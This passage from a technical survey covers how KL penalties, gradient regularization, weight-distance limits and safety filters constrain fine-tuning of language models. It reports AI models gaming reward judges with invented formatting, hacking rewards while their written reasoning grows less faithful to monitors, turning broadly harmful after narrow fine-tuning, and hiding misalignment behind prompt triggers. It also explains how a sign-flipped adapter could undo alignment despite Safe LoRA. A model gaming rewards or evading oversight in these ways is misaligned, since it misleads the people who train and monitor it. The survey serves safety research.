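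Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, so the larger policy did not overoptimize faster.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to achieve the same improvement, so a KL limit that suits one method may not suit the other. Gao and colleagues also point out that some policy changes increase divergence without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially.

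Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When the researchers added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a higher gold score. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so stopping an unpenalized run early, at the same divergence, would have worked equally well. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence, but in this experiment the gap between proxy and gold scores was larger with the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to training settings.

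Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also describes how these methods' win rates change with KL divergence. Correcting for reply length did not remove the overoptimization.

### How much divergence the preference data can support

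Early stopping requires knowing when to stop, and outside such experiments there is no gold model to consult. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a rule from the amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of possible replies are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Two limits then apply:

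- A policy with a KL budget of K nats can raise the expected reward by at most σ√(2K).
- M comparisons involve at most 2M replies, and the data contain no information about the rest. If a share p of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

The useful KL budget is therefore about ln(pM) nats. Ten times as much data adds only 2.3 nats. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful budget from about 9.2 to 11.5 nats and increases the achievable gain by about 12%.

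Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation. They optimized with best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of the reference policy, so the numbers may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which uses more KL for the same gain. The theoretical limit also levels off beyond the useful budget, so it does not explain why gold scores fall.

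### When reward errors are heavy-tailed

The simplest model of an imperfect proxy reward is the true reward plus independent noise. If both are normally distributed with equal variance, half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward, so the true reward keeps rising as the proxy does. Gao and colleagues observed the true reward decline, so the errors in their proxies must have had a different form.

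The errors may have been heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high expected proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

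For example, suppose that under the reference policy a reply's error exceeds t with probability 1/t² and is unrelated to the reply's quality. A new policy raises the probability of replies with error above t to 1/√t and otherwise behaves as before. The last column of the table shows the KL divergence needed for the same gain if the error had a light tail, exceeding t with probability e^(−t) under the reference policy.

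| Error above | Probability under the reference policy | Probability under the new policy | Gain in proxy reward | KL divergence | KL divergence with a light tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | 1% | At least 100 | 0.13 nats | About 100 nats |
| 10⁶ | 10⁻¹² | 0.1% | At least 1,000 | 0.020 nats | About 1,000 nats |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.01% | At least 10,000 | 0.0027 nats | About 10,000 nats |

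From row to row, the proxy reward rises without limit and the KL divergence approaches zero, while the true quality of the replies stays the same. No value of β prevents this, because the penalty shrinks as the reward grows. The bound on rare events still holds, so the extreme replies stay rare, but their scores are high enough to dominate the average. With a light-tailed reward, by contrast, each additional unit of reward requires about one more nat of KL divergence.

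Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the theorem, "catastrophic" means that optimization achieves nothing. Whether the rare replies also do harm depends on what they contain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit.

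The researchers then examined two reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger model's scores looked approximately normal and therefore light-tailed. On random tokens, the smaller model's scores looked normal, but the evidence for the larger model was ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best they found scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but it was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

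These results suggest that heavy tails were not a practical problem for the two models. However, they cover only the total reward, and a light-tailed total suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also expect errors to depend on quality in practice, in which case the favourable theorem does not apply. The theorem for heavy tails shows that bad policies exist but does not show that training would find them.

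A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the reward. With a cap of 10, the new policy in the last row would gain at most about 0.001.

### How the KL term enters the gradient

The theory above assumes that training really penalizes the intended KL divergence. Many implementations do something else. Nobody can add up the divergence over all possible replies, so the software estimates it from sampled tokens. Let ρ be a sampled token's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the current one. Two common estimators are

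k₁ = −ln ρ and k₃ = ρ − 1 − ln ρ.

The estimators k₁ and k₃ both average to the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one. If the thermostat's probability of choosing "on" has risen from 50% to 90%, k₁ is 0.588 for "on" and −1.609 for "off", while k₃ is 0.143 for "on" and 2.391 for "off". Weighted by the new probabilities, both average 0.368 nats.

Training uses the gradient of the estimate, though, and that gradient depends on where developers put the estimate. They can subtract it from the reward, where training treats it as a fixed number, or add it to the loss, which training differentiates and minimizes. The gradients with respect to θ are easy to compute for the thermostat with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). A positive gradient pulls the policy back towards 50/50. The last column shows what Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Comedy of Estimators* when they trained two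 language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and place | Average gradient in the example | Training of language models |
|---|---|---|
| Exact KL divergence | 0.198 | Not available |
| k₁ in the reward | 0.198 | Stable |
| k₁ in the loss | 0 | Unstable at some penalty strengths |
| k₃ in the reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |
| k₃ in the loss | 0.400 | Stable, but less accurate than k₁ in the reward |

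Putting k₁ in the loss removes the reference policy from the gradient and leaves only noise. When k₃ is used in the reward, the gradient in this example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy further from the reference.

GRPO, the widely used variant of PPO, normally puts k₃ in the loss. Shah and colleagues explain that, for each token, this gives the gradient of the KL divergence with the reference policy first, whereas the standard formula puts the new policy first. The difference is large for rare events. If the probability of a one-in-a-million action rises to 50% in a single choice, the divergence is 6.2 nats with the new policy first but only 0.69 nats with the reference first. GRPO's usual penalty therefore protects against rare actions much less than the standard formula suggests.

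Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* by comparing the factor by which each version multiplies the gradient of a sampled output's log-probability. If an output has become 1,000 times as likely as under the reference, the correct factor is ln 1,000, or 6.9, but k₃ in the loss gives 0.999. If it has become 1,000 times less likely, the correct factor is −6.9, but k₃ gives −999, which can cause huge updates. They also prove that another estimator, k₂ = ½(ln ρ)², has the correct gradient when placed in the loss.

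These proofs assume that the replies come from the current policy. Large training runs often use replies from slightly older versions, which requires a further correction that Liu and colleagues say is commonly missing.

The choice between k₁ in the reward and k₃ in the loss also affected accuracy. With β = 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model of Shah and colleagues scored 64.0% on mathematics with k₁ and 61.3% with k₃. On college physics, which it had not trained on, it scored 50.8% and 42.9%. In separate runs that used replies from much older versions of the policy, training was unstable without a penalty, and either penalty stabilized it. The rewards came from checking answers, so none of the tests measured reward hacking.

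### Gradient regularization

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose to replace the KL penalty with one on the steepness of the reward. Their method maximizes

expected proxy reward − γ × (length of its gradient)²,

where the gradient is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The method does not limit the distance from the reference policy at all.

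The argument behind it has three steps:

1. Penalizing the gradient leads training to flat maxima, where small changes to the parameters hardly change the expected reward.
2. At a flat maximum, the policy seldom produces two similar replies with very different proxy rewards.
3. If the true reward changes smoothly between similar replies, any such pair reveals an error in the proxy. Fewer pairs therefore mean a more accurate proxy.

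To apply the penalty, the method computes the gradient, takes a small trial step along it and computes the gradient again. Suppose there is a single parameter, and its gradient is 1 before a trial step of 0.1 and 1.5 after it. The change in the gradient divided by the step size is 5, so the reward is getting steeper. With a penalty strength of 0.1, the method subtracts 0.1 × 5 from the update, which reduces it from 1 to 0.5. The penalty adds little computation time overall because generating replies takes most of the time. In one setting, generation took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

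The table compares the methods on two tasks. For general instructions, the score is how often a judge model preferred the reply to a reference reply. For school mathematics, the score is the share of correct answers. The reward for mathematics came from either a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format or a small language model acting as judge.

| Task and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
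|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Instructions, 1.5 billion | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Instructions, 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Mathematics with a rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Mathematics with a judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
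| Mathematics with a judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row is a clear case of reward hacking. Without a KL penalty, the model's accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. In the runs with the smaller model, the policy learned to get high scores from the judge by using excessive brackets and invented formatting tags, even though the judge was given the correct answer. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage. With the fixed rule, which was harder to exploit, the penalty lowered accuracy or made little difference.

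Gradient regularization did best in every row. The gradient also grew as hacking began, so developers might use its norm as a warning sign. But the largest model tested had only 3 billion parameters, and the theoretical argument assumes continuous actions, whereas language models choose among discrete tokens. Ackermann and colleagues add that a proxy can have a flat maximum at a wrong answer. Gradient regularization might then encourage hacking, and developers would get no warning from the gradient.

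Ackermann and colleagues also tested reference resets, which keep the KL penalty but periodically replace the reference with the current policy. In the ideal case, each round multiplies a reply's probability by another factor of exp(r/β), before rescaling. After i rounds, the result is the same as one round with a penalty of β/i, so the limit on total drift weakens with every reset. With a 1-billion-parameter summarization model, resets did better than any fixed β they tried, raising the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%. They attribute this improvement to flatter maxima. Resets made almost no difference for a different, 1.5-billion-parameter model.

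### Which training recipes keep the penalty

Most RLHF implementations keep the penalty, but many recipes for reasoning models, which are trained on problems with checkable answers, have dropped it. In the November 2026 version of his textbook, Lambert lists RAGEN, Magistral, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Skywork OR-1 among them and attributes the change to longer training runs and rewards that are harder to overoptimize. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, says the penalty mainly hindered training, because the developers expected the model to move far from its starting point. Ackermann and colleagues add GLM-4.5 and Olmo to the list, and Liu and colleagues add DAPO.

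Other recipes keep the KL penalty. Kimi's developers kept it for stability, according to Ackermann and colleagues, and ProRL combines it with resets of the reference policy. The UK's AI Security Institute also lists DeepSeek among the developers that use a KL penalty or an equivalent term. Most of these recipes date from 2025, and the developers of the leading proprietary models do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty.

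A KL penalty may make it harder for developers to detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. UK AISI found in June 2026 that models trained with a KL penalty still learned to hack the reward, while their written reasoning became a less faithful account of what they did. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from three training seeds for one model and one for another, in programming tasks with the same three hacks.

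## Parameter distance and output distance as predictors of lost behaviour

Training a model on something new can make it lose abilities or safe behaviour it already had. Researchers in continual learning, the field that studies such losses, can directly compare limits on parameters with limits on outputs. They train a model on a new task, measure how far its parameters and outputs have moved, and check which distance better predicts what the model lost. Outside the certified regions described earlier, no proof links either distance to old behaviour, so the evidence is mostly experimental.

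### Elastic weight consolidation

The spring-like penalty that Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced comes from Bayes' rule. If the data for an old task A and a new task B are independent, then

log p(θ | A, B) = log p(B | θ) + log p(θ | A) − log p(B).

The first term on the right is minus the error on the new task, and the last does not depend on the parameters θ. All the information about the old task is therefore in the middle term, the probability of the parameters given the old data. Nobody can compute this term exactly for a large network, so elastic weight consolidation replaces it with a normal distribution centred on the old parameters. Each weight's precision (one divided by its variance) is its diagonal entry F in the Fisher information matrix. The logarithm of this distribution leads to the penalty given earlier, (λ/2) × F × (change in the weight)² for each weight.

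The approximation is good only near the old parameters, and it ignores every entry of the Fisher matrix that links two weights. Suppose the network w₂ × ReLU(w₁x) sets the mean of a Gaussian output with unit variance, both weights are 1, and the old task contains only x = 1. Both values of F are then 1, and these two changes incur the same penalty of 0.18λ:

- The weights move to (1.5, 0.67), which leaves the output unchanged for every positive x.
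- The weights move to (1.425, 1.425), which doubles the output.

The full Fisher matrix would penalize the second change 26 times as heavily as the first, but it is too large to store for a big network.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they shuffled the pixels of every image in the same new order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. A penalty with the same strength for every weight reduced forgetting but left the network unable to learn the new task properly. With the Fisher weighting, the network learned the new task and retained the old ones. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the reduction in forgetting, but found that the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

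In a harder test, one network learned ten Atari games in turn. Human-level play on all ten would earn the maximum total score of 10. The network learned several games with the penalty, but its total score stayed below 1 without it. The system also reserved a few parameters for each game and had a module that recognized which game it was playing, so the penalty was not the only protection against forgetting.

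The method stores two numbers per weight, the old value and F, which takes 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters in 16-bit precision. Storage need not grow with the number of tasks, because a sum of quadratic penalties is also a quadratic penalty. Developers need the old data once more, to compute F, and can then delete them.

### Learning without forgetting

Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, constrain the network's outputs instead and use no old data at all. Their method has three steps:

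1. Run the old network on the new task's images and record the probabilities it gives to the old labels.
2. Add output units for the new labels and train only those.
3. Train all the weights to predict the new labels while keeping the probabilities of the old labels close to the recorded ones.

For example, a network that recognizes animals might be trained to recognize furniture as well. If it originally gave a photo of a chair a 3% probability of being a dog, training encourages it to keep that probability at 3%. The probability is useless in itself, but it contains information about the function the old network computed.

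The penalty is a cross-entropy between the old and new probabilities, which differs from KL(old ‖ new) only by a constant. Before comparing the probabilities, the method takes their square roots and rescales them, which turns 90/10 into 75/25 and gives small probabilities more influence. Li and Hoiem found that other reasonable measures of similarity worked about as well.

The method must store either the recorded probabilities or a copy of the old network. It protected the old task much better than ordinary fine-tuning and usually did better on the new task too. However, the new images may represent the old task poorly. *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning* (2022) notes that the method can help when the old and new tasks look alike.

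A-LTM's developers used a nearly identical method but concluded the opposite, that preserving performance requires keeping the old data. Li and Hoiem think the main reason for the difference is the choice of tasks. They started with a network trained on a large dataset and then trained it on smaller ones, whereas the A-LTM experiments went from small datasets to large ones.

### RL's Razor

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of distance after noticing that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. They trained the language model Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and the robot policy OpenVLA 7B to pick up a can. The reward for reinforcement learning was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

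They tested the language model for forgetting on six benchmarks unrelated to the new tasks, covering common sense, truthfulness, general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. Because training settings affect both learning and forgetting, they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new tasks only by losing much of the old performance, and the loss was most severe after training on mathematics. For chemistry questions, models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters all showed this trade-off under supervised fine-tuning.

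Finding out which distance predicts the loss required far more runs than large models allow, so the experiments used a small task designed for the purpose, called ParityMNIST. A network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For an image of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies have perfect accuracy. A small network was first trained on 500 of these images and 500 pictures of clothing, then trained further on digits only and tested on how well it still recognized clothing. Supervised training used arbitrary correct labels, for example 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Each method had about 500 runs.

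The table shows R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the best-fitting quadratic curve explains. All the output distances use inputs from the new task.

| Distance from the original network | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original policy first | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, new policy first | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output probabilities | 0.56 |
| Fisher-weighted change in weights | 0.58 |
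| Spectral norm of the change in weights | 0.58 |
| Sum of absolute changes in weights | 0.34 |
| Euclidean change in internal signals | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute changes in internal signals | 0.52 |

KL divergence predicted forgetting much better than any parameter distance, even the Fisher-weighted distance, which had the advantage of a Fisher matrix computed on inputs from the old task. The Euclidean distance between output probabilities did no better than the two best parameter distances, so an output distance is not automatically a better predictor.

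Elastic weight consolidation may still work despite this result. Its penalty keeps the weights close to their old values, where the Fisher approximation is most accurate, whereas the training runs in this comparison let the weights move further.

Shenfeld and colleagues also examined reports that reinforcement learning changes only a few weights. In their experiments, the apparent sparsity came from a low-precision number format that rounded small updates to zero. With 32-bit numbers, almost every weight changed and performance stayed the same.

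### Training towards the nearest correct policy

A high R² might merely reflect some other difference between the training methods. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore calculated, for every image, the perfectly accurate policy closest to the original network's outputs. Suppose an image shows an even digit, and the network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%. The closest accurate policy gives each even digit 20% and each odd digit zero, for a KL divergence of 0.22 nats with the new policy first. Always answering "0" is just as accurate, but its divergence is 1.83 nats.

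Supervised training on labels drawn from the nearest policy caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the policy the network ends up with rather than the algorithm that trained it.

Reinforcement learning tends to find a policy close to the starting one because it samples the model's own answers and makes the successful ones more likely. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, when the reward is 0 or 1, this process converges to the policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always earn the reward. The proof assumes a convex family of policies, an assumption that generally does not hold for neural networks.

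For the language models, R² was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in estimating both accuracy and KL divergence.

### Where more divergence meant less forgetting

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but found a weaker relationship between forgetting and KL divergence. The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. They measured forgetting partly with two tests of safe behaviour. Across the runs they analysed, KL divergence had a correlation of 0.52 with lost accuracy, so a linear fit explains only about 27% of the variation in lost accuracy.

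The table gives the KL divergence on the new task, with the original policy as the first argument, and the average loss on other tasks in percentage points.

| Model and new task | Imitating its own correct answers | Imitating a larger model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, general knowledge | KL 39.3, loss 34.6 | KL 48.4, loss 28.9 | KL 4.1, loss 0.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, general knowledge | KL 3.0, loss 14.0 | KL 9.2, loss 11.9 | KL 0.4, loss 0.5 |
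| Llama 1B, Countdown | KL 796.7, loss 25.3 | KL 1,254.7, loss 24.2 | KL 70.6, gain 0.6 |

In each row, reinforcement learning had the lowest divergence and the least forgetting, but of the two supervised methods, the one with the higher divergence forgot less. Divergence predicted forgetting even less well across tasks. A divergence of 70.6 came with no loss on Countdown, while one of 3.0 came with a loss of 14 points on general knowledge. A developer could not use these data to choose one KL limit for both tasks. Each estimate came from only 100 examples, so some of the irregularity may be noise.

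### Whether limiting KL divergence would prevent forgetting

The ParityMNIST experiment is evidence that divergence causes forgetting, because forgetting fell when the researchers deliberately chose labels with lower divergence. However, the experiment relies on a task with many correct answers. If only one answer is right and the original model almost never gives it, no policy can both solve the task and stay close to that model.

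Chen and colleagues tested the usual KL penalty by removing it. Reinforcement learning caused about as little forgetting with β = 0 as with β = 0.05, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. This is probably because the policy stayed close to the original even without the penalty. The penalty was therefore mostly unnecessary in these experiments, but it could still be useful in supervised training.

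They attribute the protection to training on the model's current outputs. Simpler reinforcement learning without GRPO's advantage estimates also caused far less forgetting than supervised training. Most of the forgetting disappeared when they trained a model on its own correct answers and generated new ones at the start of each pass through the data. In simulations with simple probability curves, even the simulated version of reinforcement learning began to forget as the new target moved further away.

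A small KL divergence on the new task also doesn't guarantee that the network's outputs on other inputs stay the same. ParityMNIST has an extra input, s, which is 1 for digits and −1 for clothing. Someone could add a unit that computes ReLU(−s), which is 0 for every digit and 1 for every picture of clothing. With a large enough weight on its output, this unit would make the network give the same answer for all clothing. The KL divergence on digits would be exactly zero, even though the network would have entirely lost its old ability to classify clothing.

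Nothing in ordinary training favours such a connection, which may be why KL divergence on the new task predicts forgetting so well. The relationship describes what usually happens in training but does not bound what the resulting policy can do. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot yet explain why a larger divergence on the new task disrupts old knowledge, and that the relationship is untested in the largest models.

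### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can introduce harmful behaviour as well as erase old skills. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it advised users to electrocute themselves. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a general loss of refusals because the model can give harmful answers even to harmless questions.

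*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) defines emergent misalignment more strictly. Fine-tuning must increase misbehaviour on prompts outside the training domain, the harmful content must also lie outside that domain, and a loss of ability must not explain the increase. Researchers have produced the effect by fine-tuning on bad advice, on reward hacking in harmless tasks and even on unpopular aesthetic preferences. They disagree about its cause. Some think training strengthens a harmful "persona" already in the model, some attribute the effect to the intent that the data imply, and others attribute it to the training process.

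Measurements of the effect are fragile. According to Domingues and colleagues, the rates depend on the judge, the thresholds and a small set of questions, and models with almost the same rate can misbehave in quite different ways. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately. This was mainly because response lengths differed between the datasets. After the researchers corrected the difference, the models could again be misaligned and realigned repeatedly.

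Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal signals for a test question, recorded before fine-tuning, could partly predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. They also tried 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and dataset. None reduced broad misalignment without fitting the training data less well.

### Why a smaller parameter change can be worse

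In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues explain the effect by the size of the parameter change. According to the summary by Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), general misalignment takes a parameter change with a smaller norm than misalignment limited to the training domain, and is also the more stable solution.

If so, a limit on the norm could have the opposite of its intended effect. Suppose that two solutions fit the training data equally well, and that the broad one is at a distance of 4 from the original parameters and the narrow one at a distance of 6. The result then depends on the radius of the admissible set:

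- Below 4, the set contains neither solution, so the model cannot fully learn the task.
- Between 4 and 6, it contains only the broad solution.
- Above 6, it contains both, but nothing in the limit favours the narrow one.

Any distance limit that admits the narrow solution also admits the broad one. Tightening the limit from 7 to 5 would exclude only the narrow solution, which is the less harmful of the two. A soft penalty on the squared distance would favour the broad solution, penalising it by 16 units and the narrow one by 36.

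This argument applies to the ordinary norm and to solutions that fit the data completely. A small enough radius would still protect the model by preventing most of the learning, and a constraint set with a different shape could exclude the broad solution. Limiting how much the outputs for general questions can change would also distinguish the two solutions, since only the broad one changes those outputs much.

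### Five defences during training

Kaczér and colleagues compared ways to prevent emergent misalignment in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security, using 5,400 examples in each case. The defences were:

- **KL penalty:** adds the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the fine-tuning data, to the training error.
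- **Feature distance:** penalizes changes in the model's internal signals at every fifth layer.
- **Persona-vector steering:** adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the internal signals during training. The weights then have less reason to move in that direction, and developers remove the addition afterwards.
- **Inoculation prompting:** instructs the model during training to act as an evil assistant, so that it can follow the instruction instead of changing its general character.
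- **Interleaved data:** mixes in ordinary, harmless examples amounting to 5% of the fine-tuning data.

A refined version of the last defence selects examples whose answers are much less likely under deliberately misaligned models than under the original model, and excludes refusals. To keep the test fair, none of these misaligned models had been trained on the dataset under attack.

Another language model scored answers to 24 general questions and to questions from the training domain. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers, averaged over the four datasets. The researchers wanted a low rate on general questions and a high rate in the training domain, which would suggest that the defence had not stopped the model from learning its narrow task.

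| Defence | General questions, 7B | Training domain, 7B | General questions, 32B | Training domain, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 30.3 | 44.4 |
| KL penalty | 1.6 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 18.7 |
| Feature distance | 18.8 | 36.0 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Persona-vector steering | 0.8 | 22.8 | 0.6 | 13.1 |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5 | 34.6 | 4.5 | 31.7 |
| Interleaved data, random | 2.2 | 35.5 | 5.2 | 41.2 |
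| Interleaved data, selected | 1.0 | 36.3 | 4.5 | 40.7 |

The KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment but also about half of the narrow learning. Changing the penalty's strength did not avoid this trade-off. On the 7-billion-parameter model, a coefficient of 0.03 preserved almost all the narrow learning but left broad misalignment at 10.7%. A coefficient of 0.3 reduced broad misalignment to 0.04% but also reduced narrow learning to 4.5%.

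The feature distance result is weak evidence about whether limiting internal signals works. Coefficients from 0.01 to 1 all had practically no effect on either rate, so the penalty was probably too weak to constrain training.

Kaczér and colleagues then measured the loss in accuracy on three harmless tasks. The first was arithmetic with the meanings of + and × swapped. The second was answering questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. In the third, a 3-billion-parameter model learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

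| Defence | Exchanged operators | Faroese questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.3 |
| None | 30.0 | 41.6 | 90.7 |
| KL penalty | 0.0 | 44.6 | 87.7 |
| Feature distance | 29.4 | 39.5 | Not reported |
| Persona-vector steering | 34.9 | 48.8 | 38.3 |
| Inoculation prompting | 34.6 | 43.0 | 91.0 |
| Interleaved data, random | 28.5 | 40.9 | 91.3 |
| Interleaved data, selected | 36.1 | 40.3 | Not reported |

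With the KL penalty, the model learned nothing about the exchanged operators. The original model gives the right answers to these problems low probability, so every correct policy has outputs far from the original's, and the penalty does not distinguish this harmless departure from a harmful one. The penalty did not hinder learning in Faroese, however, so how much it would limit learning in practical use remains uncertain. Persona-vector steering was the best defence against broad misalignment but ruined reinforcement learning.

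Selected data, a defence that adds examples of the behaviour that should survive and does not limit any distance, gave the best balance. Most of these figures come from single runs. Without any defence, the code dataset caused only 4% broad misalignment in the smaller model, which makes the methods hard to compare there.

The KL penalty's protection is also temporary. Kaczér and colleagues cite a finding by Soligo and colleagues that the broad misalignment returns after a little further training without the penalty. Domingues and colleagues add that some defences only hide the problem, producing models that pass standard tests but misbehave when a prompt contains a certain trigger.

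### Projecting adapter updates onto an alignment direction

The size of a parameter change is a poor guide to its effect, so another option is to restrict its direction. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to LoRA, a common and efficient way to fine-tune language models. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix unchanged and adds an adapter ΔW, the product of two thin matrices that together contain far fewer numbers than the original.

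Safe LoRA requires no data and no extra training. For each layer, it subtracts the weights of the base model, which has only learned to predict text, from those of the chat model. The difference, V, represents what alignment training changed. After ordinary fine-tuning, the method projects the adapter onto the directions in V:

projected ΔW = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ ΔW.

It then computes the cosine similarity between the original and projected adapters, which is 1 if they point the same way. If the similarity is below a threshold, it replaces the layer's original adapter with the projected one, and otherwise it leaves the adapter unchanged.

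Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5, where 1 is safest. The score was 1.18 with Safe LoRA and 1.06 with a faster formula, VVᵀ divided by the norm of V. They report that the model stayed about as safe as before fine-tuning. Balancing safety and usefulness well required projecting about 11% of the layers in this model and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The threshold needs tuning. *SafeMERGE* (2025), for example, searched values from 0.1 to 1.0 when applying the method to Llama and Qwen models.

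It is unclear whether the projection works for the reason given. If V is square and invertible, the exact formula is the identity, so its success in the test must depend on V having a lower rank or on rounding. The faster formula also rescales the adapter, so it is not a true projection. For example, if V is diagonal with entries 0.3 and 0.4, its norm is 0.5 and the formula multiplies the two directions by 0.18 and 0.32. Some of the safety gain could therefore come from weakening the harmful update instead of redirecting it. Shrinking the same adapters without changing their direction would help test this.

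*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) offers better evidence that the direction of an update matters. Safety training with LoRA changed the weights more than full fine-tuning did, but changed the model's internal signals on harmless inputs less. The LoRA updates overlapped little with the main directions of the original weights. Their similarity was typically below 0.1, compared with more than 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

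But restricting an update to the directions in V does not ensure safety, because it ignores the update's sign. The update −V lies within the permitted directions and has a similarity of 1 with its own projection, so Safe LoRA would leave it unchanged. Adding it to the chat model would restore the base model and undo all the alignment training. An adapter usually has too low a rank to equal −V exactly, but it can reproduce the largest components of −V, which also pass the exact test.

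## Safety filters on actions and outputs

A safety filter can stop an unacceptable action even if training has ruined the policy that proposed it. If the filter lets through only actions that keep the system inside a safe set, the system stays there whatever the policy proposes. The proof of this requires knowing which states are safe and what each action will do, but it does not depend on the policy's weights, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without redoing the proof.

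### Safe sets that actions can maintain

A usable safe set must exclude states in which a violation is already unavoidable, such as when a car is too close to a wall to stop. A car that can brake at no more than 5 m/s² needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s. The safe set contains only the states in which the stopping distance is no longer than the distance to the wall. Braking fully from any of these states keeps the car in the set.

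Control theorists call such a set controlled invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside. According to *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), computing safe sets exactly is practical only for systems with up to three or four state variables. For larger systems, designers usually use a smaller set that they can describe.

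### The control-barrier condition

A control barrier function, h, describes the safe set with a single number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The filter limits how fast this number may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

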